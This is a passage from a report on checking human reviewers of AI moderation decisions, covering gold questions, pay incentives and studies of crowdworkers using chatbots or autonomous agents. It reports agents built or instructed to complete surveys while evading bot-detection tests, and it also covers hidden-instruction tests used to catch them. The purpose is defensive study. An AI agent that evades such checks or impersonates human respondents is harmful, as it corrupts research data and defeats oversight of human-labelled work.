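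The students in the blood-cell experiment got no feedback in the main part either, yet they missed more when cancer was rare, probably because the experimenters had told them the proportion before every block. So a queue with few targets is most dangerous when workers know how rare the targets are, whether from feedback or from a manager's remark. Workers who learn nothing about the proportion may instead gradually widen their idea of what counts as unsafe.

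Wolfe's participants ranged from people with no medical experience to doctors. Medical students were better at the task, but expertise made no difference to the size of the effect.

### A queue full of false alarms

An escalation queue can create these conditions. A company that fears missing threats will have its AI judge escalate anything faintly suspicious, and most of it will be harmless. If 50 out of 1,000 escalated replies are unsafe, the correct answer is "acceptable" nineteen times out of twenty, and each correct answer strengthens workers' habit of pressing it.

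Plain accuracy scores make this worse. For example, two groups of workers might have almost the same d′, about 2, and differ only in how readily they say "unsafe".

| | Reluctant crew | Ready crew |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies caught, out of 50 | 25 | 40 |
| Acceptable replies wrongly called unsafe, out of 950 | 19 | 114 |
| Accuracy | 95.6% | 87.6% |

The reluctant crew has much higher overall accuracy, but it misses half of the unsafe replies. A worker who pressed "acceptable" every time without reading would score 95%. The ready crew catches 15 more unsafe replies and wrongly flags 95 more acceptable ones, so it is better if missing an unsafe reply is more than about six times as bad as flagging an acceptable one. That may well be true for threats or drug doses. Either way, the company has to score missed unsafe replies and wrong flags separately, or its gold questions will train workers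 to miss unsafe replies.

The rare cases workers look for depend on whether they can see the AI's label. Workers who can't see it look for unsafe replies, while those who can have a job closer to spotting the AI's errors. A more accurate AI judge makes those errors rarer, so workers will probably catch a smaller share of them, though they should also overturn fewer correct labels.

This result complicates checking a random sample of accepted cases, which can reveal a judge's confident errors. If the judge is right on 95% of the cases it accepts, about one in twenty labels in that sample will be wrong, compared with eight in twenty in an escalation queue where the judge is right on 60%. Mixing the sample into the escalation queue, without marking which cases are which, should help keep workers alert to errors, though it would also make errors rarer in the queue as a whole.

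### Using gold questions to change the mix

The company can choose its gold questions, though it can't change how many unsafe replies there are. Epping and colleagues tested the effect of this choice in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs. A third of the images were gold questions with feedback, and the people who scored best on them won small cash prizes. Cancerous cells made up 20% of the unlabelled images throughout, but their share of the gold questions was 20% for some workers and 50% for others.

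When 20% of the cells in the gold questions were cancerous, individual workers missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal ones. When 50% were cancerous, workers missed fewer and raised more false alarms, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The unlabelled images were equally hard for both groups, but workers in the 50% group were more willing to say "cancerous".

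In the experiment, some workers were also asked for a probability instead of a yes or no. A worker who would have answered "no" can then say "40%", which records some of their doubt. When 20% of the gold questions were positive cases, averaging nine probabilities produced far fewer misses than counting nine yes-or-no votes, which missed 28%.

Probabilities can also be corrected afterwards. Epping and colleagues used the gold questions to fit two numbers, α and β, in the formula

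ln(f / (1 − f)) = α ln(p / (1 − p)) + β

where p is the original probability and f the corrected one. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, 40% becomes 64% and crosses the line to "cancerous", while 10% becomes only 23% and stays below it. The researchers did this for each worker and then again for the crowd's averages. Correcting the workers alone made things worse, with individual misses rising to around 60%. After the second correction, the crowd missed only about 9% of cancerous cells, with false alarms on about 3% of normal ones.

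The difference carried over to AI models trained on the labels. Image classifiers trained on the plain votes missed 24% of cancerous cells in new images, close to the 28% that the votes themselves missed. An AI judge trained on labels from a crowd that often misses rare cases will probably miss many of them too.

A company could also begin each shift with a set of gold questions in which half the replies are unsafe. In Wolfe's study, a block with 50% melanomas and feedback made people more willing to say "melanoma" in the following block. The effect was as strong in the second half of that block as in the first, and the delay between blocks made no significant difference, even though some people waited a day or more. These experiments didn't test judgements of chatbot replies, which require workers to interpret a policy as well as recognise a pattern, so a company should first try this with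 some of its workers. It will also need enough genuine unsafe replies for the gold set, which is hard when they are rare, and workers will start to recognise any that it keeps reusing.

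## What pay changes

A check makes workers more careful only if they lose something by failing it or gain something by passing. How much they lose or gain depends on the level of their pay, its form (by the item, by the hour, or with a bonus for accuracy) and the risk of losing the money or the job for poor work. Experiments on pay seem to contradict one another partly because they vary different factors.

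### More money for the same work

In a 2009 experiment, Mason and Watts paid people to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures back in order. The pictures were two seconds apart, so they were hard to order when traffic was slow, according to The Penn Gazette. Workers on higher pay sorted more pictures but were no more accurate. They also thought the work was worth more, so Mason and Watts suspected that the higher rate had changed workers' idea of a fair price without motivating them. Nesta describes a small experiment on labelling information during disasters in which higher pay reduced accuracy.

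Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, found that higher pay could improve the quality of work. They added 20 spelling mistakes to an article and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them. The table compares three payment schemes with a plain offer of $0.50.

| Payment | Typos found, compared with the plain $0.50 | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50, guaranteed to anyone who finds one typo | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |
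| $0.50, plus $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| $0.50, plus $1 for finding 75% of the typos that other workers found | 1.3 more | $0.97 |

The guarantee made a difference, which suggests that workers had not felt sure of their $0.50. A Mechanical Turk buyer could reject poor work, which cost the worker the fee and hurt their approval rating. Workers seem to have worked harder to avoid this, and harder still when more money was at stake. When everyone got the extra $1, workers with the guarantee found 1.3 fewer typos than workers without it.

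Gratitude is a less likely explanation. In a second experiment, workers looked for differences between pairs of pictures. Those who unexpectedly received an extra $1 did about as well as those who knew from the start that the task paid $1.50. So a higher flat rate can improve quality, probably because workers think they might not get the money.

### Bonuses for accuracy

In the proofreading task, the accuracy bonus worked as well as giving everyone $1 and cost about a third less. Setting the target anywhere from 25% to 75% of the typos that others had found made little difference. A target of 100% brought no clear improvement, possibly because some workers gave up. The size of the bonus mattered more. Five cents had little or no effect, and across all the amounts tested, workers found about 1.4 more typos for each extra dollar.

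Bonuses didn't help with every task. Ho and colleagues also asked workers to transcribe handwriting and short clips of heavily accented speech. Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, so there was little room to improve. They got only 75.4% of the spoken words right, but a bonus didn't help either, probably because listening harder doesn't make an unfamiliar accent much clearer.

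The researchers call a task effort-responsive if people can do it better by trying harder. In the proofreading task, each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found, while in the two transcription tasks time and accuracy were not significantly related. The researchers suggest running a small pilot at a fixed fee and checking whether the workers who take longer are more accurate.

More effort probably helps workers check the health chatbot's reply about the dose on a medicine leaflet, since a worker who keeps looking will usually find the right leaflet. Effort helps untrained workers less with the false claim about two drugs, where a bonus may just lead them to spend longer and still get the answer wrong.

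*Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* points out that the positive results for pay come from tasks whose answers a researcher can check. Most survey answers can't be checked, so these findings may apply better to a fallback layer than to a survey, provided the company knows the right answers to some of its cases.

### Clear rules against a bonus

*Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen, 2023) compared a bonus with better instructions. In the study, 307 people on Prolific judged whether each of 100 building entrances was barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group got a vague standard that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. A second got detailed rules on steps, kerbs and ramps, and a third got an incomplete version of those rules. Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 base pay if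 at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

| Change | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| From the vague standard to detailed rules | 74.9% to 85.6% | 2.56 to 2.95 |
| From no bonus to a bonus | 78.2% to 80.1% | 2.47 to 3.14 |

The detailed rules raised accuracy by almost 11 points, while the bonus raised it by about 2 and slowed workers down more. The bonus made a statistically significant difference only for workers who had the detailed rules, and their accuracy reached 86.7% with it. Workers given incomplete rules, which didn't mention that a ramp needs a handrail, were 76.8% accurate, barely better than those given the vague standard.

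The comparison favours the rules, because the researchers used the same rules to decide which answers were right. A worker with the vague standard might reasonably have accepted a ramp without a handrail, and the researchers would have counted that as an error. This is less of a problem for a company that wants workers to apply its policy, since knowing the policy is part of the job.

The bonus was also a weaker incentive than it looks. A worker who is right on 78% of images has about a 62% chance of getting at least eight out of ten right, and one who is right on 86% has about an 85% chance. Eight extra points of accuracy therefore earned a worker about 69 pence more on average. The paper's subtitle mentions "higher pay", but the paper didn't test a higher flat rate.

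### Paying by the item or by the hour

With a fixed fee per item, hard items pay less per hour. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues studied this in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, using Mechanical Turk workers who drew boxes around faces in photographs. A photograph with one to seven faces paid $0.16, so workers earned 16 cents per face if there was one and just over 2 cents per face if there were seven. Photographs with eight to fourteen faces paid $0.44. As the number of faces rose, workers missed more of them and drew less accurate boxes.

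Matching the pay to the work made the results worse. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the boxes matched the correct ones.

| Payment or feedback | Score |
|---|---|
| The two fixed fees | 73.7 |
| $0.04 per face, set in advance | 69.1 |
| $0.04 for the photograph, with the rest as a bonus afterwards | 59.5 |
| The two fixed fees, plus gold questions that showed workers their mistakes | 75.5 |

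When pay varied by photograph, workers chose the best-paid ones first, which also took the most work. Hettiachchi and colleagues suspect that workers offered the later bonus were reluctant to do extra work for money they might never receive. Feedback on gold questions helped, and helped more once the researchers tied warnings and bonuses to the results. In a moderation queue, though, feedback can also teach workers that unsafe replies are rare.

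Hourly pay removes the penalty for spending longer on a hard case, but it also lets people work less for the same money. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, separated this effect from differences in who chooses hourly pay. Data-entry workers in a large online labour market chose between a standard rate per item and a randomly varied hourly wage. Herbst then raised the wage of some hourly workers to the highest level on offer, so that people who had accepted different offers worked for the same pay.

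Herbst found that hourly pay reduced the value of workers' output by 8.74% of the average. That loss might be acceptable if workers judged more carefully in return, but Herbst measured data entry rather than the accuracy of labels on difficult cases. Hourly contracts can also encourage rushing, because a vendor that pays by the hour may still set quotas, as Hettiachchi and colleagues note.

### When careful work pays

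Suppose a worker can handle an escalated case carefully in t_c minutes or take a shortcut, such as guessing or asking a chatbot, in t_r minutes. A minute of the worker's time is worth v, and the fee for the case is F. The company checks a share p of cases, a check exposes a shortcut with probability d, and the worker then loses L. On average, the worker ends up with:

careful work: F − v·t_c

shortcut: F − v·t_r − p·d·L

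Careful work pays better only if

v(t_c − t_r) < p·d·L

If a worker's time is worth $0.25 a minute, and a case takes 4 minutes with careful work or half a minute with the shortcut, the shortcut saves the worker $0.875 per case. If the company checks 5% of cases and a check exposes the shortcut 40% of the time, a worker who takes the shortcut has a 2% chance of being caught on each case. Being caught therefore has to cost the worker more than $0.875 / 0.02 = $43.75 for the shortcut to lose money on average.

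The fee F is the same on both lines, so it drops out of the comparison. Doubling it makes the job more attractive, but a worker who takes the shortcut gets the extra money too. Withholding a fee of about a dollar for a bad answer doesn't help much either, because a worker has to risk losing more than $43.75 to be deterred from the shortcut. In practice, a loss that large means losing future work.

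Higher pay can raise L by making the job worth keeping. The worker in this example could earn $15 an hour elsewhere. If the job pays the equivalent of $17, a worker who is dropped loses $2 for each remaining hour of work, so the threat of being dropped is strong enough only if the worker expects at least 22 more hours. At $20 an hour, 9 hours are enough. If the project ends tomorrow, the worker has little to lose even at a good rate, unless the vendor also controls access to the next project.

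Higher pay can also change who applies. In Herbst's experiment, a 10% higher wage offer attracted additional workers whose productivity was higher by 1.9% of the average. This held after he accounted for demographics and work experience, so screening applicants on those traits wouldn't fully replace a better offer. But the average productivity of hourly workers rose by only about 1%.

A higher fee can even make shortcuts more tempting. If the queue never runs out, a worker can spend the minutes saved on more cases, so each minute is worth what those cases pay. Raising the fee for a four-minute case from $1 to $2 raises the value of a minute from $0.25 to $0.50, and the loss then has to exceed $87.50 to deter shortcuts. The higher fee also makes the job worth more, so the overall effect depends on how long the worker expects to keep it.

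Hard cases are the most tempting because they take the longest to do properly:

| Minutes for careful work | Value of the time the shortcut saves | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.13 | $6.25 |
| 4 | $0.88 | $43.75 |
| 12 | $2.88 | $143.75 |

A worker with $50 to lose would do the first two kinds of case carefully and take the shortcut on the third. Escalation tends to fill the queue with the third kind, for which a company may also have the fewest gold questions. If the shortcut is a chatbot whose answers usually pass, d might be 5% instead of 40%, and a worker would need to have more than $350 to lose to do even the four-minute case carefully. Checking 20% of cases instead of 5% would lower that threshold to $87.50.

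This calculation assumes that workers care only about time and money. Many people take care because they like the work or want to do it well, and Ho and colleagues' model allows for this by letting the cost of good work be negative. Such workers don't need a threat, but a company can't easily tell in advance who they are.

### Paying for judgments that have no answer key

Checking preference labels may not expose shortcuts, because careful people can disagree about which of two replies is better. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a careful annotator from a less careful one. On three of the four preference datasets they examined, it took roughly 100 to 500 labels per annotator, even with an ideal statistical test. If each annotator labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert might have to redo a large part of the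 work.

Liu and colleagues propose giving annotators some pairs twice and checking whether their answers match. Let η be the share of pairs that an annotator judges carefully, and let δ describe how inconsistent even careful answers are. The chance that two answers match is

1/2 + η(1 − δ)/2

With δ = 0.1, a fully careful annotator gives matching answers 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs gives them 86% of the time.

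The formula covers only careless annotators who guess at random. If the company paid for consistency, an annotator who always copied answers from the same chatbot could earn the full bonus without judging anything. Repeated pairs are therefore a poor basis for pay in a fallback layer unless other checks rule out such habits.

The paper also compares a threshold bonus, which pays a fixed amount to anyone who passes, with proportional pay, which rises with each matching pair. It measures how far each falls short of what the company could achieve if it could directly see how careful workers were. For workers who dislike risk, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a threshold bonus and 1/n with proportional pay, where n is the number of repeated pairs. Going from 100 repeats to 400 would cut the shortfall to about 44% of its earlier size with the threshold bonus and to 25%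 with proportional pay. These results come from theory and simulations, and the paper does not show that real annotators respond the same way.

Another option is to pay workers for predicting what other workers will say. In a Mechanical Turk experiment reported in *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters*, workers were most accurate under a scheme of this kind. Such a scheme would be risky for escalated cases, because workers who expect their colleagues to follow the AI judge would earn the most by giving its label, even if they have noticed that it is wrong.

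### What workers report about their conditions

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Communications Workers of America, describes a survey of 160 US data workers, along with 15 interviews. The median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available.

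Unpaid waiting makes a job less worth keeping. A worker who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight hours without pay averages less than $12 an hour. By the inequality above, that worker has less to lose from taking shortcuts, although someone with no other job available may still be very afraid of being dropped.

Some employers set an estimated time for each task. More than half of the workers with such a target felt it was often too short for accurate work. If a case takes four minutes to judge properly and the target is two, a careful worker may be penalised for being slow, and the threat of losing the job encourages workers to take shortcuts to meet the target.

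In the same survey, 87% of workers said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, and the report also lists unclear evaluation metrics as a problem. Workers who don't know what counts as a good answer can't reliably earn a bonus by trying harder. The reviewer on Project Lily who complained about changing and conflicting rules may have had the same difficulty.

These accounts are workers' testimony, published by a union that campaigns for better conditions. They give plausible causes of poor work but do not show how many errors each one produces, because the survey did not measure label accuracy.

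Highly paid specialists may face some of the same problems. *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them* (Hendrix, 2026) presents Posada's argument that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers, although his own research followed workers in Venezuela. An attorney earning $400 an hour has a lot to lose if the work is steady, but much less if the project is about to end. A company could measure the effect of time pressure by giving a random half of its workers longer time targets and comparing the two groups on the same gold questions.

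## How often workers cheat or hand the task to an AI

A chatbot is probably the most tempting shortcut for a worker, because it is quick and its answers are usually accepted. Published estimates of how often workers use one range from 1% to 84%. The studies differ in platform and task, and most of all in what they counted.

### Five workers who didn't judge the case honestly

Suppose five workers label the painkiller reply "acceptable":

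- The first presses a button without reading.
- The second isn't the person the company recruited. He rents the account from its owner and barely understands the policy.
- The third pastes the case into ChatGPT and picks the label it suggests, which makes this an AI-assisted response.
- The fourth has an autonomous agent that opens cases and clicks on labels while she does something else.
- The fifth sees that the dose is dangerous and picks the wrong label on purpose.

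The company receives the same label from all five workers but needs to respond to each one differently. Gold questions should expose the first and fifth workers, who will score badly on them, and an identity check might expose the second. Neither method does much to catch the third, a real, registered person who scores well whenever ChatGPT is right.

Different kinds of cheating do different amounts of damage. If honest workers are right on 70% of cases with two possible labels, a worker who clicks at random is right on 50%, and a saboteur who always reverses an honest judgment is right on 30%. A worker who copies answers from a chatbot with the same opinions as the AI judge is in effect approving the judge's decisions without checking them.

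Researchers have sometimes confused bots with inattentive people. According to the Association for Psychological Science, Webb and Tangney treated failed attention checks on Mechanical Turk as a sign of bots, and Sulik objected in 2024 that people fail such checks too. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* found that differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had an effect several times larger than that of agents or chatbot help.

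### What each study counted

The oldest estimates come from summarising scientific abstracts, a task that suits chatbots well. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) asked 161 people on Prolific to write such summaries, and used a classifier trained on human and AI summaries to estimate how many came from an AI. A similar experiment ran on Mechanical Turk a few weeks earlier, in 2023.

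Two other studies relied on how people typed. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026) flagged anyone on Prolific who pasted text or pressed too few keys for the length of their answer, then checked each case by hand. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They suspected anyone who copied a passage of the survey and pasted in a passage from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI.

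The largest study, *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), used chat histories and Prolific records donated by 408 people who used ChatGPT at least once a week. The researchers matched the two by time and counted a submission as AI-assisted if ChatGPT had supplied at least part of an answer. An AI model classified the submissions, and it agreed with a human on 88 of 100 submissions.

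The last two studies looked mainly for autonomous agents. *AI Agent Prevalence* automatically checked the software environment in which respondents took the survey. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) used five tests, including typing patterns, hidden instructions and questions designed to reveal superhuman abilities.

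| Study | Platform and task | Sign of AI use | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier experiment, 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | Classifier and keystrokes | 33–46% of workers |
| Veselovsky and colleagues | Prolific, summaries | Classifier | 33–35% of 161 workers |
| Asher and colleagues | Prolific, three behavioural studies | Pasting or too few keystrokes | About 9% of 928 participants |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific, short survey | Copying and pasting, or admission | 8% of 50 participants |
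| Xu and Malkin | Mechanical Turk, same survey | Same | 83.7% of 49 participants |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific, more than 127,000 studies | ChatGPT histories | 1.0% of 712,930 submissions |
| *AI Agent Prevalence* | Ten platforms, survey | Automated check for agents | 11–16% on Mechanical Turk, 1% or less elsewhere |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven platforms, survey | Failing any of five tests | 6% (Prolific) to 41% (Mechanical Turk) |

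The highest rates all come from Mechanical Turk, which has since closed, so they don't describe any workforce that a company can hire today.

### Why the figures can all be true

Counting workers gives a much higher figure than counting submissions. Sehgal and colleagues found that 68% of their 408 workers had used ChatGPT on a Prolific study at least once, although only 1% of submissions were affected. These workers had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who turns to ChatGPT once in every thousand submissions has an 83% chance of doing so at least once in 1,750:

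1 − 0.999¹⁷⁵⁰ ≈ 0.83

Two-thirds of the workers had used AI, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. A company that assumed two-thirds of its labels came from AI would therefore have greatly overestimated the share in this case.

AI use also depends on the task. Summarising an abstract takes a person several minutes and a chatbot a few seconds, so workers probably use AI for it more often than for an ordinary questionnaire. Sehgal and colleagues examined submissions from the whole range of work on Prolific, much of which gives people little reason to use a chatbot. A third of workers could therefore use AI on summaries even though the rate across all submissions is near 1%.

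The measured rate also depends on what researchers treat as a sign of AI use. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) reports that 45% of people in a Prolific pilot tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question. One answer included the phrase "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do", so it almost certainly came from a chatbot. But people also copy text to look up a word or check their spelling, so 45% is an upper limit on the share who pasted from a chatbot. Xu and Malkin required a more specific pattern and found it in four people out of 50, or 8%. With so few people, the true rate could be from about 2% to 19%, a range that includes the 9% that Asher and colleagues found.

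A search for agents would also miss most of the cases in the ChatGPT histories, because in those a person opened the study, read at least some of it and asked for help. Zhang and colleagues warn that their tests may not catch people who use AI to add to their own answers.

Asking workers directly isn't a good substitute for any of these methods. When Sehgal and colleagues surveyed a separate group on Prolific, 11% said they had used AI to help with a study. Another part of the group took a list experiment, where people report only how many statements on a list are true, so they never have to admit to a specific one. The resulting estimate was 14%, which wasn't significantly different. But about 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, and if they behaved like the weekly users who donated their histories, at least 43% of the whole group should have used it on a study. Some may have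 forgotten a single chat from two years earlier, and a list experiment can't correct for forgetting.

Whether workers admit to using AI also seems to depend on how the question is worded. In research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, roughly a third of about 800 Prolific workers admitted to using AI on open-ended questions at least sometimes. In the study by Veselovsky and colleagues, strict behavioural signs identified 31 workers as having used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it afterwards. All 150 people in Xu and Malkin's three Prolific groups denied using it.

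The 1% figure may be too low, because the researchers saw only ChatGPT histories and 76.5% of the workers also used another AI service more than once a month. On the other hand, choosing people who used ChatGPT every week should have raised the rate. Even if other services had contributed as many assisted submissions as ChatGPT, the total would be only 2%. Workers who had submitted AI-assisted work might have refused to take part, but participants donated their chats months before anyone asked for their Prolific records. Those who declined the second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed.

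### A few workers, who are nearly always paid

In the same study, 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. They averaged about 217 each, while the others averaged fewer than seven. AI use was much more concentrated than submissions overall, so these 21 had not simply done more studies. Without them, the rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4% instead of 1%.

Given this pattern, checking workers is more effective than checking single answers. If 1% of labels come from a chatbot, a company that inspects labels at random will find about one in every hundred it examines, assuming it can recognise them. If a few people produce most of these labels, evidence about a worker that is too weak to judge one answer can add up over several weeks. Sehgal and colleagues recommend collecting such evidence for each worker across studies, much as a vendor can with gold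 questions.

About 53% of the ChatGPT-assisted submissions included help with a bounded answer, such as a choice, a rating or a number. Prolific's optional detector for AI text screens only open-ended answers, so it would miss this help. This matters for a fallback layer because moderation labels are bounded answers, and a label alone doesn't show whether a person or an AI chose it.

AI use rarely took up the whole task. 40% of the assisted submissions involved only one exchange with ChatGPT. In the rest, the chat typically covered 29% of the time the worker spent on the study. Workers seem to have asked for help with particular questions and done the rest themselves. A worker who did this would answer the easy gold questions unaided and use the chatbot for hard cases, so their gold scores would be little help in telling whether they answered the hard cases themselves.

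Sehgal and colleagues confirmed 60 submissions with a final payment decision in which workers had used AI even though the study instructions they pasted into the chat prohibited it. Researchers paid for all 60, though with so few cases the true rejection rate could still be as high as about 5%. Overall, they approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions and 99.7% of unassisted ones. The chance of being caught, as used in the earlier pay calculation, was close to zero.

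Assisted submissions also tended to be longer and better paid. This is consistent with workers taking shortcuts when doing so saves more time, but doesn't prove it, because nobody assigned the tasks or fees at random. Longer tasks also give workers more time to open a chatbot, and using one may itself make the task longer. In Xu and Malkin's small experiment, the rate of suspected AI use was 2% for a ten-minute survey and 8% for the five-minute version, a difference that could easily be chance.

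The rate did not rise over the three years to February 2026, even though the models improved greatly. This is reassuring about workers getting help from chatbots on Prolific, but less so about autonomous agents, which became widely available only near the end of that period.

### The dispute over autonomous agents

The debate about AI agents began with the finding, described earlier, that an agent could pass almost every standard attention check. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person. He and Frederick then audited one platform, treating typing speed and pasting as signs of AI use, and argued in a letter to PNAS that contamination was real and substantial. Sehgal and colleagues cite a rate of 4.4% from that letter.

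Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that this argument conflates three things: people who use a chatbot for some answers, agents that complete a survey after a person gives them the link, and agents that operate on a panel with no person involved. Westwood demonstrated the second. An agent of the third kind would have to build up a credible account history, pass the platform's device checks and behave normally over many studies. Rothschild and colleagues also complain that Westwood withheld his code and that the later letter doesn't provide its survey, sampling method or analysis. They suspect the reported rate is too high because there is no sign that the auditors first took the usual steps against AI use.

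There are reasons to be careful with both sides' claims. PNAS rejected the reply in May 2026. One of its authors, Gordon, works for Prolific, and Rothschild used to advise the company. Prolific also funded *AI Agent Prevalence* and built the detector it used. According to Retraction Watch, that detector caught all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of 124 completed by people. However, the chatbot surveys came from only five agents. With 124 people, the true rate of false alarms could still be over 2%, so the few cases flagged on most platforms might all have been human.

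Zhang and colleagues provide the best independent evidence. They first gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. On Prolific, 6.0% failed, which is not significantly different from the in-person rate. On five other platforms that remain open, between 8.6% and 19.6% failed, significantly more than in person. So Rothschild and colleagues appear to be right about Prolific, while Westwood's worry has more support on other panels.

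The two sets of results still don't fully agree, since *AI Agent Prevalence* found agents at 1% or less everywhere except Mechanical Turk. This may be partly because the tests by Zhang and colleagues also pick up unusual typing and pasting, which a person using a chatbot could produce. *AI Agent Prevalence* also recruited people with high approval ratings. The respondents it flagged did poorly on consistency and comprehension, which is typical of older scripted bots rather than chatbots.

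A smaller argument about reaction-time experiments also produced much stronger evidence that agents can do the work than that they are already doing it. Van der Stigchel and colleagues thought that odd response times in their Prolific data might indicate bots. Chetverikov (2026), in *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, replied that odd times don't imply bots. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* (2026) accepts the criticism but presents videos of bots completing three such experiments.

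### What an undetected agent costs

Zhang and colleagues also commissioned an agent whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The final version escaped detection every time, although the designer didn't try to get past reCAPTCHA. It took 22.5 minutes per survey, compared with about eight for a person, and cost $6.23 to run, while the survey paid $1.

Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, point out that the cost of running AI agents is what currently protects surveys, and that this cost has been falling quickly.

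Agents are too expensive for people who earn a dollar per survey, but contractors may already earn enough to make using one worthwhile, so a company can't assume that the expense will deter them. At $50 an hour, roughly the rate on Project Lily, 22.5 minutes of work pays $18.75, three times what the agent cost. A contractor also uses the same dashboard every day and can learn which habits lead to questions, much as the designer could practise on the survey. The comparison is rough, because labelling conversations isn't the same as completing a survey and a vendor may have better identity checks.

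### Requests and obstacles

The simplest deterrent is to ask people not to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this on another 720 Prolific workers, again with a summarization task. They asked some workers directly not to use AI, only hinted that others should use their own words, and gave the rest neither instruction. They also made AI harder to use for some workers by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste.

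The classifier estimated AI use at 27.6% when there was no request and no obstacle. The direct request together with the image lowered it to 15.9%, so about one worker in six still ignored the rule. The hint alone lowered it by about 2 points, which could have been chance, so a company should state the rule plainly. Workers who saw the direct request also kept slightly fewer of the abstract's key terms in their summaries, perhaps because they were reluctant to reuse its wording.

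Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific to promise not to use AI. None of them were suspected of using it, versus four of 50 in the comparison group, but the groups were too small for this difference to be statistically significant.

Blocking copy and paste led some Mechanical Turk workers to give junk answers. Among the 51 people in that version of the survey, 29.4% gave answers such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies, and 13.7% left no keystroke data, probably because they had altered or disabled the page's code. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% still used AI. This can't be compared directly with the 83.7% in the unrestricted version, because that estimate relied on the copying and pasting that the block removed. A company that blocks pasting loses one of its best signs of AI use and may get careless answers instead. The block might work better on a panel with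 more conscientious workers.

Asking for answers without AI can also stop some AI agents from completing a survey. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told three commercial agents to fill out a survey. Gemini's agent refused in all 90 runs, on every version. When the survey asked for answers without AI, Claude's agent refused in all 30 runs and Perplexity's in most, completing seven. Telling an agent to avoid detection made it less likely to finish the ordinary survey. But a worker who wants to use an agent only needs to find one that doesn't refuse. Zhang and colleagues got Perplexity's browser and two other commercial agents to complete their survey with instructions of fewer than 150 words.

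Stricter measures include spoken answers, webcams, live sessions and screen recording. Xu and Malkin suggest that platforms could offer the locked-down browsers that universities use for exams. All of these cost more and intrude on workers' privacy. Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that people with reason to avoid a register, such as undocumented workers and political minorities, would be the first to leave. A company that needs Malay speakers who understand local slurs may not be able to do without these workers.

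### Shared accounts

There is some indirect evidence that several people may work through one account, or one person through several. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. Asher and colleagues found that the people they flagged were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which may mean somebody else was answering for them. But honest workers can share a home or office network, so a shared address warrants a closer look but doesn't prove fraud.

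The people Asher and colleagues flagged also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else. If scores follow a normal curve, a gap of 1.5 would put a typical flagged participant above about 93% of the rest. A company that gives its hardest cases to its highest scorers could therefore be choosing the people who rely most on AI or on someone else's help.

Account fraud is especially damaging when a vendor charges for its workers' professional credentials. If an attorney passes the vendor's test and then lets a cousin use the login, the company pays an attorney's rate for a layman's view of tenancy law. An identity check at recruitment doesn't prevent this, so an auditor should ask how often the vendor repeats the check and whether it compares the devices and locations behind different accounts. Gold questions in the worker's own specialty would also help, provided a chatbot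 can't answer them.

### Dismissals in contractor pools

In *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, Lin (2026) considers settings with supervision or identity checks less risky than open ones. Contractor pools often have both, but Cox's reporting on OpenAI's contractors suggests AI use is still a familiar problem there.

Cox spoke to three contractors, who worked on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. One said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and that vendors constantly dismiss people for it. Another, who found no joy in the job and wanted "a little boost", admitted to using AI and shared a termination letter that mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, which employed two of the people Cox interviewed, said that its contracts ban AI and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used it on a task.

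None of this gives a rate. The first contractor said "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but a hundred dismissals among ten thousand contractors would fit that description and be only 1%. Dismissals also leave out anyone who wasn't caught.

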